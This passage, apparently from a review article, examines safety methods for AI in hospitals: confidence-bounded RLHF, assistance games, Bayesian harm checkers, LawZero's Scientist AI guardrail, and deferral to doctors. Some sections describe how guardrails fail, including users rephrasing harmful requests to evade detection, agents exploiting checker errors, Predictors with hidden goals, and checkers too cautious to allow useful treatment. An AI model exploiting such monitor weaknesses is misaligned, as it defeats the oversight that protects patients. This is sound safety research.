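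Suppose the limit is 0 and the costs measured on the test prompts have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. With 4,000 prompts, the bound is −0.30 and the model passes. With 400, the bound is +0.14 and the same model fails because there is too little evidence that it is safe. The algorithm can return an unsafe model only if the bound falls below the true average cost, which happens at most 10% of the time.

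Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that also limits average cost but has no margin or final test. They trained three small models:

- For Llama-3.2-3B, when both methods gave safe responses, the reward model preferred HC-RLHF's 70.2% of the time. GPT-4 compared the two methods on 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.
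- For Qwen2.5-3B, when both responses were safe, the reward model preferred HC-RLHF's 92.2% of the time.
- For Qwen2-1.5B, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times with δ = 10%, and it never returned an unsafe model.

For all three language models, the cost model classified at least 97% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe. In a single trial with Llama at five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the two strictest.

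These results are better evidence about the cautious training than about the final test, because all 30 Qwen2-1.5B models passed and the algorithm never had to return "No Solution Found". If the 30 runs were independent, zero failures would support a failure rate below about 10%, which only just matches the promised limit.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to average cost as measured by the learned cost model. If that model misses a dangerous drug interaction, the test will too. The experiments can't expose such mistakes because they used the same cost model to determine which responses were safe.

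An average can also hide rare disasters. If 999 responses each have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 500, the average is about −1.5 and the upper bound about −0.9, well within a limit of 0. A hospital could run the same kind of test on a more direct measure of harm, such as the share of responses that doctors judge dangerous, but it would need enough test cases to detect dangerous responses that are rare.

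Even the limit of 0 is hard to interpret. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every cost would leave its predictions unchanged. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF omits them. Without those terms, preference pairs don't determine which cost separates safe responses from harmful ones, so a developer would have to set the limit using responses that people have labeled.

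Even if the chance of returning an unsafe model is limited to 10%, more than 10% of released models can be unsafe. Suppose that 90 of 100 training runs produce an unsafe model. If the test passes 9 of those and all 10 safe ones, it stays within the limit, but nearly half of the released models are unsafe. The guarantee also depends on users' prompts resembling the test prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

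### Treating the user's goal as unknown

All of these methods fix a measure of what people want before anyone uses the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced an alternative, the assistance game, in 2016. In it, the person and the assistant share one goal, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities from what the person says and does.

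This gives the assistant a reason to ask. Suppose it can book a patient for surgery, and there is a 70% chance that she wants the operation. Booking is worth 10 if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0.

- Booking at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Asking first, and booking only if she agrees: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Asking is better unless the downside of asking is greater than 6. The same reasoning applies if she tries to cancel a booking. Her attempt is evidence that she doesn't want surgery, so an assistant that pursues her goal has a reason to let her cancel.

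The main objection is that this reason to ask weakens as the assistant becomes more certain. If it puts the chance that she wants surgery at 99.5%, booking at once is worth 9.85 and asking is worth 9.95. Asking adds only 0.1, so it isn't worthwhile if the question itself lowers the value by even 0.2. At that level of certainty, if patients answer such questions wrongly more than about 1% of the time, booking has the higher expected value whatever she says.

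That would be reasonable if the 99.5% were right. But an assistant can become certain by mistake, especially if its list of possible goals omits the real one. Further evidence then only moves probability from one wrong goal to another. The formal version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes that both players know the starting probability of each goal, which a real assistant would have to estimate. Reserving some probability for unlisted goals would still give the assistant a reason to ask, but the developer would have to guess how much to reserve.

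### Do language models ask when they should?

Current models don't reliably ask questions when they are uncertain. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) had three models that handle both text and images play simple games in which they had to work out what a speaker was referring to. Even when instructed to ask if uncertain, the models often failed to do so appropriately. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families had to infer a person's hidden goals from a plan. None asked a question, but the prompts told them to identify the goals, which may have discouraged questions.

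Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built the assistance-game calculation into software around a language model. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. The language model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It proposes actions and scores each one against every possible goal, which gives the value of acting now.
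3. It proposes questions and simulates the user's answers. For each answer, it updates the weights and estimates the value of the best action that would follow.
4. The software subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering, and asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

On simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also outperformed a system that always asked by around 6%. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when their reasoning effort was increased.

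REVOIR also adapts to how serious a mistake would be. On ambiguous factual questions, it found that asking for clarification first often had no benefit when users could easily correct a wrong answer. An assistant that orders the wrong injection can't rely on a later correction, so a hospital would need to set a high penalty for wrong actions.

These results don't yet show that REVOIR would work with patients. Language models simulated the users, and the method missed more than 40% of their preferences on the household tasks. It also relies on the language model to list the user's real goal and judge how likely it is, so a confident mistake there can lead it to skip a question it should ask.

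## Can a separate checker block actions that might do harm?

An assistant that is certain of the wrong goal has no reason to ask the user before acting. A developer can guard against this with a separate checker, often called a guardrail, that estimates the risk of each proposed action and blocks the dangerous ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed a checker whose risk estimates come with a mathematical guarantee. They wanted a guarantee because testing can miss bad behavior.

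### How the checker estimates risk

The checker keeps many theories of how the world works. Each theory starts with a weight, its prior, and gains weight when it predicts the data better than the others. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for any proposed action.

Suppose a hospital's AI system proposes giving a new drug to patients who already take a common blood thinner. Under theory A, which has a weight of 0.98, the drugs don't interact and the probability of harm is 0.001. Under theory B, which has a weight of 0.02, they do interact and the probability is 0.5. The weighted average is

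0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%.

The same theory is true for every patient, so out of 1,000 patients the drug would harm about 1 if A is true and about 500 if B is, rather than 11.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a vote can approve a disastrous action. The committee can avoid this by acting on its most pessimistic member's estimate, which is the max-min rule applied to theories. But a checker that took every absurd theory into account would block everything, so it needs a way to exclude implausible ones.

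The paper's test ranks the theories from the highest weight to the lowest. The checker keeps a theory if

its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the weights of all theories ranked above it),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the top theory survives, and a smaller α keeps more. Theory B survives if α is 0.02 or less. The checker then uses the highest probability of harm among the surviving theories, which is 50% with B and 0.1% without it. If the hospital's limit is 5%, the checker blocks the drug as long as B survives, whereas a checker using the average would allow it.

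### What the bound guarantees

Let δ be the chance of failure that the hospital accepts. The main bound requires α to be less than δ times the true theory's prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the surviving theories,

for every action the checker ever considers. If the true theory's prior was 0.1 and δ is 10%, α must be below 0.01. Theory B survives, so the bound is 50%.

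The proof depends on how far the true theory's weight can fall. Misleading data can lower the weight, but 1/weight doesn't rise on average, so it has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. A true theory that starts with a weight of 0.1 therefore has at least a 90% chance of never falling below 0.01. Because the weights add up to 1, a theory with a weight of at least 0.01 passes the test for any α below 0.01. When the true theory passes, the highest estimate among the theories that pass is at least as high as the true theory's.

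The paper also gives a weaker bound that doesn't discard any theories. It multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, takes the largest product and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example, this gives

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 1.

No probability exceeds 1, so the weak bound says nothing here.

The main bound assumes that the true theory is on the checker's list with a prior above zero, and that the checker calculates the weights exactly. To choose α, a developer also needs a minimum value for that prior. Unlike conformal prediction, the bound doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones, because a theory can describe how cases change.

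### What happened in a simulated game

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the checker in a game in which an agent picks one of ten actions, up to 25 times. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features earn rewards. There are 1,024 possible rules, few enough for the checker to calculate every weight exactly. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety.

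With α close to 0, the checker rejected almost every action, and the agent had few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the checker rejected very few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the checker performed much like one that used the weighted average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the opposite.

The guarantee applies only at overcautious settings. Each rule had a prior of about 0.001, so a 10% failure allowance requires α below about 0.0001. The intermediate settings, which let the agent earn something, were far above that. At high values of α, the checker usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

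Even a checker that knew the true rule allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action. Twenty-five actions at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A hospital would therefore have to set its per-action limit based on the total risk over a course of treatment.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop a system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes the system, which would only answer questions with probabilities and would have no goals of its own. Canada and Germany are funding the work with C$300 million, according to BetaKit (*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

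The system's core is a Predictor trained on data that separate established facts from claims. For example, the data record a company's statement that its drug is safe only as something the company said, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. Unlike RLHF, which rewards answers that people like, the Predictor's training rewards only agreement with a fixed body of evidence, regardless of the effects its answers might have.

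The Predictor also acts as a guardrail on its own answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system returns "noprediction" instead.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the formal rule in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm, p, if it releases an answer and if it withholds it. It converts both estimates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and blocks the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds by a set amount. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, which adds 1.1 to the log-odds, but release one that raises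 it from 50% to 60%, which adds only 0.4. The paper limits how extreme the probabilities can be, which may prevent the guardrail from blocking very low-risk answers but does not prevent it from releasing high-risk ones. A hospital would also need an absolute limit on the probability of harm.

This guardrail also uses a single probability averaged over theories, so it lacks the 2024 checker's protection against harm predicted by a plausible minority theory. In the drug example, it would start from 1.1% instead of 50%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recommend a cautious threshold to allow for errors in the estimate.

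Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals. It limits the probability of a Predictor that is dangerous even behind its guardrail to

C × R.

Before training, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the limit would be one in 10,000. The researchers argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards such a pattern. The system doesn't exist yet, so nobody has measured either number in one.

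The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computation, which are probably a hospital's main concern. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes deliberate misuse and larger systems built on the Predictor, and proposes experiments to test the assumptions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to existing models.

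### Checkers that use today's language models

Several research teams have already built simpler checkers around language models:

- *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the chance that a response will turn out unsafe from the model's token probabilities at the start of it. To create training examples, the researchers sample many continuations of the same opening. If 30 of 100 are unsafe, the target is 30%.
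- *PL-Guard* (2026) has a language model estimate the probability of simple statements about a response, and then applies written rules. Suppose a rule blocks any response that recommends a dose without knowing the patient's age. If the two conditions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and are independent, the rule applies with probability 0.72. A hospital can inspect and edit the rule without retraining the model.
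- *CORA* (2026) trains a small model to score the risk of each action that an agent proposes on a phone. It sets the blocking threshold with conformal risk control, using past actions labeled harmful or harmless.
- *OSGuard* (2026) prompts a model to check each action on a computer before it runs. If the checker blocks an action, it explains why and the agent tries again. The task ends as a failure if the agent runs out of attempts.

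These systems show that a separate checker is practical, but they don't implement the 2024 proposal. Each relies on one model's estimate of risk instead of comparing rival theories and using the most pessimistic one. If that model hasn't learned about a drug interaction, a logical rule or a calibrated threshold won't supply the missing fact.

### Proving safety before use

A more demanding approach is to prove that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that determines how far the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee, which may be a probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider their own checker part of this program. The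 weighted theories serve as its world model, and the harm bound is part of its verifier.

The checker recalculates the risk for every action, while a proof can cover all of a device's actions in advance. *AI and World Models* (2026) favors using AI to design devices and write proofs of their safety, and using conventional software to check those proofs. For an insulin pump, one could try to prove that the controller never delivers more than a set amount per hour. This proof requires a model of the pump and its software but not of the whole world. Proving that the dose will never harm the patient would also require a reliable model of the patient's body, meals and other drugs.

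A proof is therefore most useful for a narrow rule about a well-understood machine. Nobody has a world model good enough to support a proof about open-ended medical or legal advice. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is a research agenda for agents that learn models which software can verify and correct as they go. The Bayesian checker requires less, since it can work with several uncertain theories. A forum post with the same title as the 2024 paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent* describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety.

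### If the true theory is missing or very unlikely

The harm bound doesn't apply if the true theory isn't on the list. The checker may then settle on the theory that best fits past data, even if that theory is wrong about a new drug. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that their theories can be written in natural language, mathematics and computer code, which together can express every known scientific model.

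But a longer list leaves less weight for each theory. The researchers suggest a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of a theory's description. If each additional bit halves the prior, a theory that takes 50 bits to describe, about six characters of ordinary text, has a prior of roughly 1 in 10^15. With a 10% failure allowance, α would have to be below about 10^−16, and the checker would have to act on theories that the data had almost ruled out.

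A developer also can't look up the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises this kind of problem when it asks whether anyone can enforce the bound's assumptions without already assuming the safety they are meant to establish. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, but they list this as an open problem.

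### If the checker can only approximate

No computer can calculate exact weights for every theory of medicine. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights and to search for pessimistic theories that are still plausible. They leave open how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them, as language models exploit errors in a reward model. The 2026 paper recommends wider safety margins and withholding answers when the approximation is poor, but this helps only if the system can detect that it is poor.

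*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI accepts that a guardrail must be as capable as the system it oversees, and the critics ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. This is a serious objection to relying on a checker against determined attackers, whose attacks the 2026 paper excludes from its guarantee. It matters less for a doctor who asks in good faith.

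### Who defines harm?

The 2024 checker needs data about when harm occurs rather than a written definition of harm, and its designers leave collecting that data to future work. In the 2026 paper, the developer describes the harmful event in ordinary language. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this choice "very difficult" and don't claim to resolve it. They argue that the description needn't be perfect, because only the guardrail uses it and the Predictor is never trained to pursue it as a goal.

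Records of harm can also be wrong. Suppose a hospital records deaths on its wards but not after discharge. A theory that predicts all deaths and one that predicts only recorded deaths may fit the hospital's data equally well, yet give different predictions for a treatment that kills people a week after they go home. Averaging the two predictions would give a lower estimate of the risk than the first theory does, but the 2024 checker would use the more pessimistic theory if α is small enough to keep that theory under consideration.

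### When caution blocks too much

Some simple theories fit any amount of data but wrongly predict that harmless actions will cause harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a limit on how often such theories would block a useful action. They suggest the system could learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior.

In the drug example, the checker needs outside evidence before it can discard theory B. With α = 0.009, two patients who took both drugs without harm would reduce B's weight from 2% to about 0.5%, and the checker would discard it. But as long as the checker keeps B, it blocks the treatment that would provide this evidence, so the hospital has to get it from a clinical trial or from patients treated elsewhere. A checker that used the average would allow the treatment and learn from the results. A single harmed patient would raise B's weight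 to about 91%, and the checker would then block the drug. That might be acceptable if the harm is a rash, but not if it is fatal or takes years to appear.

The 2026 guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. Its designers say that settings where silence is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action. For a patient with chest pain, treating and waiting might both exceed a 5% limit on the chance of harm under some plausible theory. The simulated game ended when the checker rejected every action, but a hospital would still have to treat the patient or wait.

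## Does it help to pass doubtful cases to people?

When a checker blocks every option, or a model trained to abstain declines to answer, somebody still has to decide, and in a hospital that is usually a doctor. Passing the case on is worthwhile only if the doctor is more likely than the model to get it right, and by enough to justify the doctor's time.

### The deferral rule

Suppose the model is right with probability p and the doctor with probability h. An error costs E and a review costs T, in the same units. The hospital should defer the case if

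(1 − h)E + T < (1 − p)E,

which simplifies to

h − p > T/E.

If the penalty is 100 for an error and 2 for a review, the doctor's chance of being right must exceed the model's by more than 2 percentage points for a review to be worthwhile. If the penalty for an error is 1,000, a lead of just over 0.2 points is enough. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also combines a penalty for the expert's errors with a fixed penalty for consulting the expert.

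A hospital that defers whenever the model's confidence is below 90% ignores h. The table compares that threshold with the deferral rule for four invented kinds of case, with E = 100 and T = 2.

| Kind of case | Model right | Doctor right | 90% threshold | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common infection | 95% | 96% | Keep | Keep |
| Rash, seen only in a photo | 80% | 78% | Defer | Keep |
| Chest pain, patient in the room | 80% | 95% | Defer | Defer |
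| Dose for a patient on many drugs | 92% | 99% | Keep | Defer |

If the four kinds of case are equally common, both rules send half the cases to doctors. The threshold rule gets 90% of final decisions right. The deferral rule gets 92.25% right because it sends doctors the cases about doses instead of those about rashes.

A doctor's advantage often comes from information that the model lacks. Hullman and colleagues note that a number of studies have found that people do worse on average than statistical models when both work from the same information. A doctor may add a lot by examining the patient but little by rereading the typed note the model was given. In either case, a doctor may have to sign off for liability reasons.

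### Learning where people err

To estimate h, a hospital needs past cases that record both the doctors' decision and the correct answer. Learning to defer is a family of methods that use such records to train a "rejector", a model that chooses who handles each new case. A simple rejector predicts p and h separately and compares them.

Other methods train the rejector to lower the overall loss directly. That loss jumps whenever a decision changes from right to wrong, so an algorithm that improves a model in small steps can't minimize it. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag replaced this loss with a smooth substitute and proved that minimizing the substitute leads to the best deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Their method trains the predictor and the rejector together. Later "two-stage" methods train only the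 rejector, which suits a hospital that buys a finished language model.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested two-stage deferral on chest X-rays, using image classifiers rather than language models. Its main dataset, Collab-CXR, has 324 X-rays that radiologists read with and without AI help. Besides classic deferral, the study tested a version with three options: accept the AI's answer, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist and show them the AI's output as guidance. The table gives accuracy, using the best version of each deferral method.

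| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Classic deferral | Deferral with optional guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, classic deferral did no better than the AI alone. Optional guidance raised accuracy to 97.5% while sending 38.2% of cases to a radiologist. The other two datasets provide weaker evidence because the researchers simulated the answers of both the AI and the guided radiologists.

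The gain on Collab-CXR is surprisingly large. A rejector given only the disease in question, not the X-ray, also reached 97.5%, though it could only assign each disease to one kind of reader. Classic deferral had the same information and gained nothing. Sun and colleagues tentatively attribute this to overfitting on a fairly small dataset. The result needs repeating before a hospital relies on it.

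The 38.2% figure may also overstate the saving in work. A rejector that decides by disease sends the same diseases to a radiologist on every X-ray, so a radiologist still has to open every image. Sun and colleagues also had to merge up to ten radiologists into one average reader, because different combinations of them had read different images. This hides differences between radiologists that a hospital would want to know about, such as which of them tend to miss fractures.

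### From robots to language models

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) used a simpler rule for robots that plan with a language model. The model scores possible next actions, and conformal prediction turns the scores into a prediction set. If the set holds one action, the robot performs it. If it holds several, as when someone says "bring me the cup" and there are two cups, the robot asks a person to choose.

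If the set contains the right action 90% of the time and the person always chooses correctly, the robot acts correctly at least 90% of the time. If the robot asks in 30% of cases and the person answers 5% of those questions wrongly, the figure could fall to 88.5%. The rule also doesn't account for how serious an error would be, so the robot asks just as readily when the wrong choice would do no harm.

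A hospital using a language model may have no records from which to learn when to defer to an expert. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) propose an algorithm that learns this while in use. It can measure confidence by how many of several sampled answers agree, and it uses the experts' reviews to estimate the accuracy at each level of agreement.

People review only the cases that the system defers. Suppose that answers on which all samples agree are correct 70% of the time. There is a 17% chance that the first five reviewed are all correct. A system that treated this as proof that such answers are always correct would accept every one from then on, and no further reviews would reveal the mistake.

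The algorithm from Saketos and colleagues estimates the model's accuracy as the lowest value still reasonably consistent with the expert reviews. With settings for 50,000 questions, five right answers out of five give an estimate of 7%, and 100 out of 100 give 88%. The system keeps passing questions to experts until it has enough evidence to stop. The researchers tested it with Qwen models on mathematics and medical exam questions. They assumed that experts are always right, so the method learns where the model makes mistakes but not where experts do.

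A model that lacks information could also ask for it before involving a doctor. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests clinical models on all three choices, using synthetic cases. For Qwen, it reports a trade-off between safety and autonomy. It doesn't count any deferral as clinically correct, because no validated labels show when deferral is appropriate. Without such labels, it is unclear whether a model that defers more often is safer or just makes more work for doctors.

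### What wrong advice does to the person

The deferral rule treats h as fixed, but seeing the model's answer can change it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

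In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found a drop from 44% to 3%. The other three experiments also tested small payments. People gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically. Each cell gives the figure without AI, then with it.

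| Experiment | Questions declined | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Across the unpaid conditions, correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. The AI group must therefore have given up some right answers that they would have reached alone. They were also more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 in the unpaid conditions of the second experiment, compared with 30 for people without AI.

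When the AI was available, payment made people consult it less and answer more questions correctly, but didn't restore their willingness to decline. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI answered 76% of the questions wrongly and lost about 6 cents per question on average, while those without AI lost about half a cent. Both groups would have done better by declining every question, as would the language models that scored below zero when errors carried a penalty.

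These figures don't measure how often AI advice is wrong in ordinary use, and the effect may be weaker when the advice is usually right. The participants weren't experts, the stakes were tiny, and the paper didn't test safeguards such as uncertainty labels. It had not yet passed peer review when IBM Think interviewed Capraro.

Still, the setting somewhat resembles deferral, because a hospital defers the cases on which its model is most likely to be wrong. If doctors see the model's answer, the hospital may lose some of their independent judgment. In that case, it should measure h while doctors can see the answer, since their accuracy before the system was introduced may no longer apply.

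Another precaution is to have doctors record their own view first. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* proposes a method in which the expert lists possible answers and the AI then edits the list, using one threshold to remove answers and another to add them. The aim is to recover answers the expert missed without undoing judgments that were already right.

### Showing people the doubt

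Prediction sets can help people make better decisions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 450 people on three tasks: recognizing objects in photos shown for about a fifth of a second, judging the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in sentences. Some people got no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set, which was shorter when the model was more certain. The researchers matched the two kinds of list on coverage, which is how often a list includes the right answer.

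People shown conformal sets were the most accurate on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people who always saw three answers. They weren't consistently faster.

But the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on emotions, so a person with a prediction set did worse than the model alone. The same was true for names, though not for photos. The participants were members of the public, and doctors working in their own field might add more.

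The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. Single-answer sets need care, though, because they can include the correct answer less than 90% of the time even when coverage across all sets is 90%. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports another large online experiment, in which prediction sets were no better than simpler displays for easy images, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage for images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

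People also use the sets in different ways. Hullman and colleagues describe some participants who chose an answer and then checked whether it was in the set, and others who used the set to decide which answers to consider. If the set omits the true diagnosis, a doctor who chooses an answer first may notice a disagreement, while a doctor who starts from the set may never think of the true diagnosis.

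There is less evidence on stated confidence. People take a model's confidence scores into account, but *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* acknowledges that further work must separate the effect of calibration from how people choose to use the scores.

Doubt expressed in words is easy to misread. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* finds that language models and people attach substantially different numerical levels to expressions of uncertainty. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a model's reply that two language-model judges classified as advice to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician read it as deferring the decision, and thought the patient needed a definite urgent recommendation. This is one case from a small, deliberately selected sample, but it shows why a system should mark a deferral explicitly instead of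 relying on a hedge.

Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, argue that researchers should test uncertainty methods with the people who will use them. They reviewed 40 methods intended to help users and found that human studies were rare. None of the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers used involved decisions with harmful consequences. They propose comparing people who receive no AI advice, people who receive advice alone, and people who receive advice with a measure of its uncertainty.

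Good calibration does not make such a test unnecessary. Devic and colleagues cite an experiment in which people performed better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. Overstated confidence might help people who give advice too little weight, but it would be dangerous for people who defer to advice as readily as Marcoccia and colleagues' participants did.

One objection is that human studies are slow and expensive, while benchmarks let researchers improve methods quickly. Devic and colleagues reply that it is worse to deploy a method that misleads users or loses their trust. A reasonable compromise is to use benchmarks to discard weak methods and test the rest with doctors before deployment.

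### When reviewers fall behind

Suppose a hospital network handles 10,000 cases a day and defers 30% of them to doctors, who spend ten minutes on each. The 3,000 reviews take 500 hours a day. If each doctor reviews cases for seven hours a day, the network needs 72 doctors working only on reviews.

If only 60 doctors are available, they can review 2,520 of the 3,000 cases that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 480 a day. After ten days, 4,800 cases are waiting, and a new case waits almost two days for review. A correct review two days late may be useless to a patient with chest pain. Reviewing urgent cases first helps those patients if the system identifies them, but everyone else waits longer.

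Saketos and colleagues include the queue in their deferral rule by adding the cost of extra waiting to the cost of a review. In a simple version, a reviewer finishes one case in each time step with probability μ, and each waiting case costs w per step. If no more cases arrive, clearing a queue of b cases has an expected waiting cost of

w × b(b + 1) / 2μ.

A case that joins 99 others in a review queue adds 100 times as much waiting cost as one that joins an empty queue. In tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when reviewers kept up, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they didn't.

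The rule saves money on average by accepting less reliable answers as the queue grows. A doubtful dose that would go to a doctor at nine in the morning might go straight to the patient at four in the afternoon. When the queue is full, the system releases the model's answer however doubtful it is. A hospital that has promised a fixed error rate can't allow this, so it needs spare reviewers or a safe way to hold cases back.

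Doctors could instead clear all 3,000 cases by spending 8.4 minutes on each, but then an accuracy measured at ten minutes may no longer hold. Fatigue could lower it further. Suppose the model gets 1,000 of the 10,000 cases wrong, and 700 of those errors are among the deferred cases. The final error rate depends on how many of the 700 the reviewers correct:

| Share of deferred errors corrected | Errors left | Final error rate |
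|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 370 | 3.7% |
| 70% | 510 | 5.1% |

Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly overrule 2% of the 2,300 deferred answers that were right, they add 46 errors. Reviewers are especially likely to make mistakes here because deferral selects hard cases. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people working without help were less accurate on the examples that were difficult for the model. A hospital that measures its doctors on ordinary cases will therefore probably overestimate how well they handle deferred ones.

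People also need to check some of the 7,000 cases that the model handles itself, because otherwise nobody would notice if its error rate rose. Reviewing a random 1% adds 70 cases a day, or just under 12 hours of work. Over 20 working days, that gives 1,400 checked answers, enough to estimate an error rate of about 4% to within roughly one percentage point.

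## What goes wrong in real clinics, courts and other critical settings?

Checking 1,400 answers lets a hospital estimate an error rate of about 4% fairly well, but it reveals very little about a fatal error that occurs once in 10,000 cases. Laboratory tests of language models also tend to use single questions with known answers. In real use, a task may have dozens of steps, the right answer may never be known, and patients, documents and models keep changing.

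### How many cases rule out a rare failure?

A run of 149 independent answers without an error is enough to support a limit of 2%, but stricter limits need much longer runs. To show with 95% confidence that a small failure rate is below p, a hospital needs about

n = 3/p

failure-free cases, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5% at that point. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 cases without a single failure. If one failure turns up, the requirement rises to about 47,000. A test of 10,000 cases is too small, since a system that fails once in 10,000 cases on average would get through it without a failure 37% of the time.

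These figures hold only if every case is an independent test. Suppose the 30,000 cases are ten questions about each of 3,000 patients, and misreading a patient's record makes all ten answers wrong. The hospital then has only 3,000 independent tests, which support a limit of 1 in 1,000. If errors on the same patient instead have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for reward models with shared errors gives the equivalent of about 5,500 independent tests and a limit of roughly 1 in 1,800.

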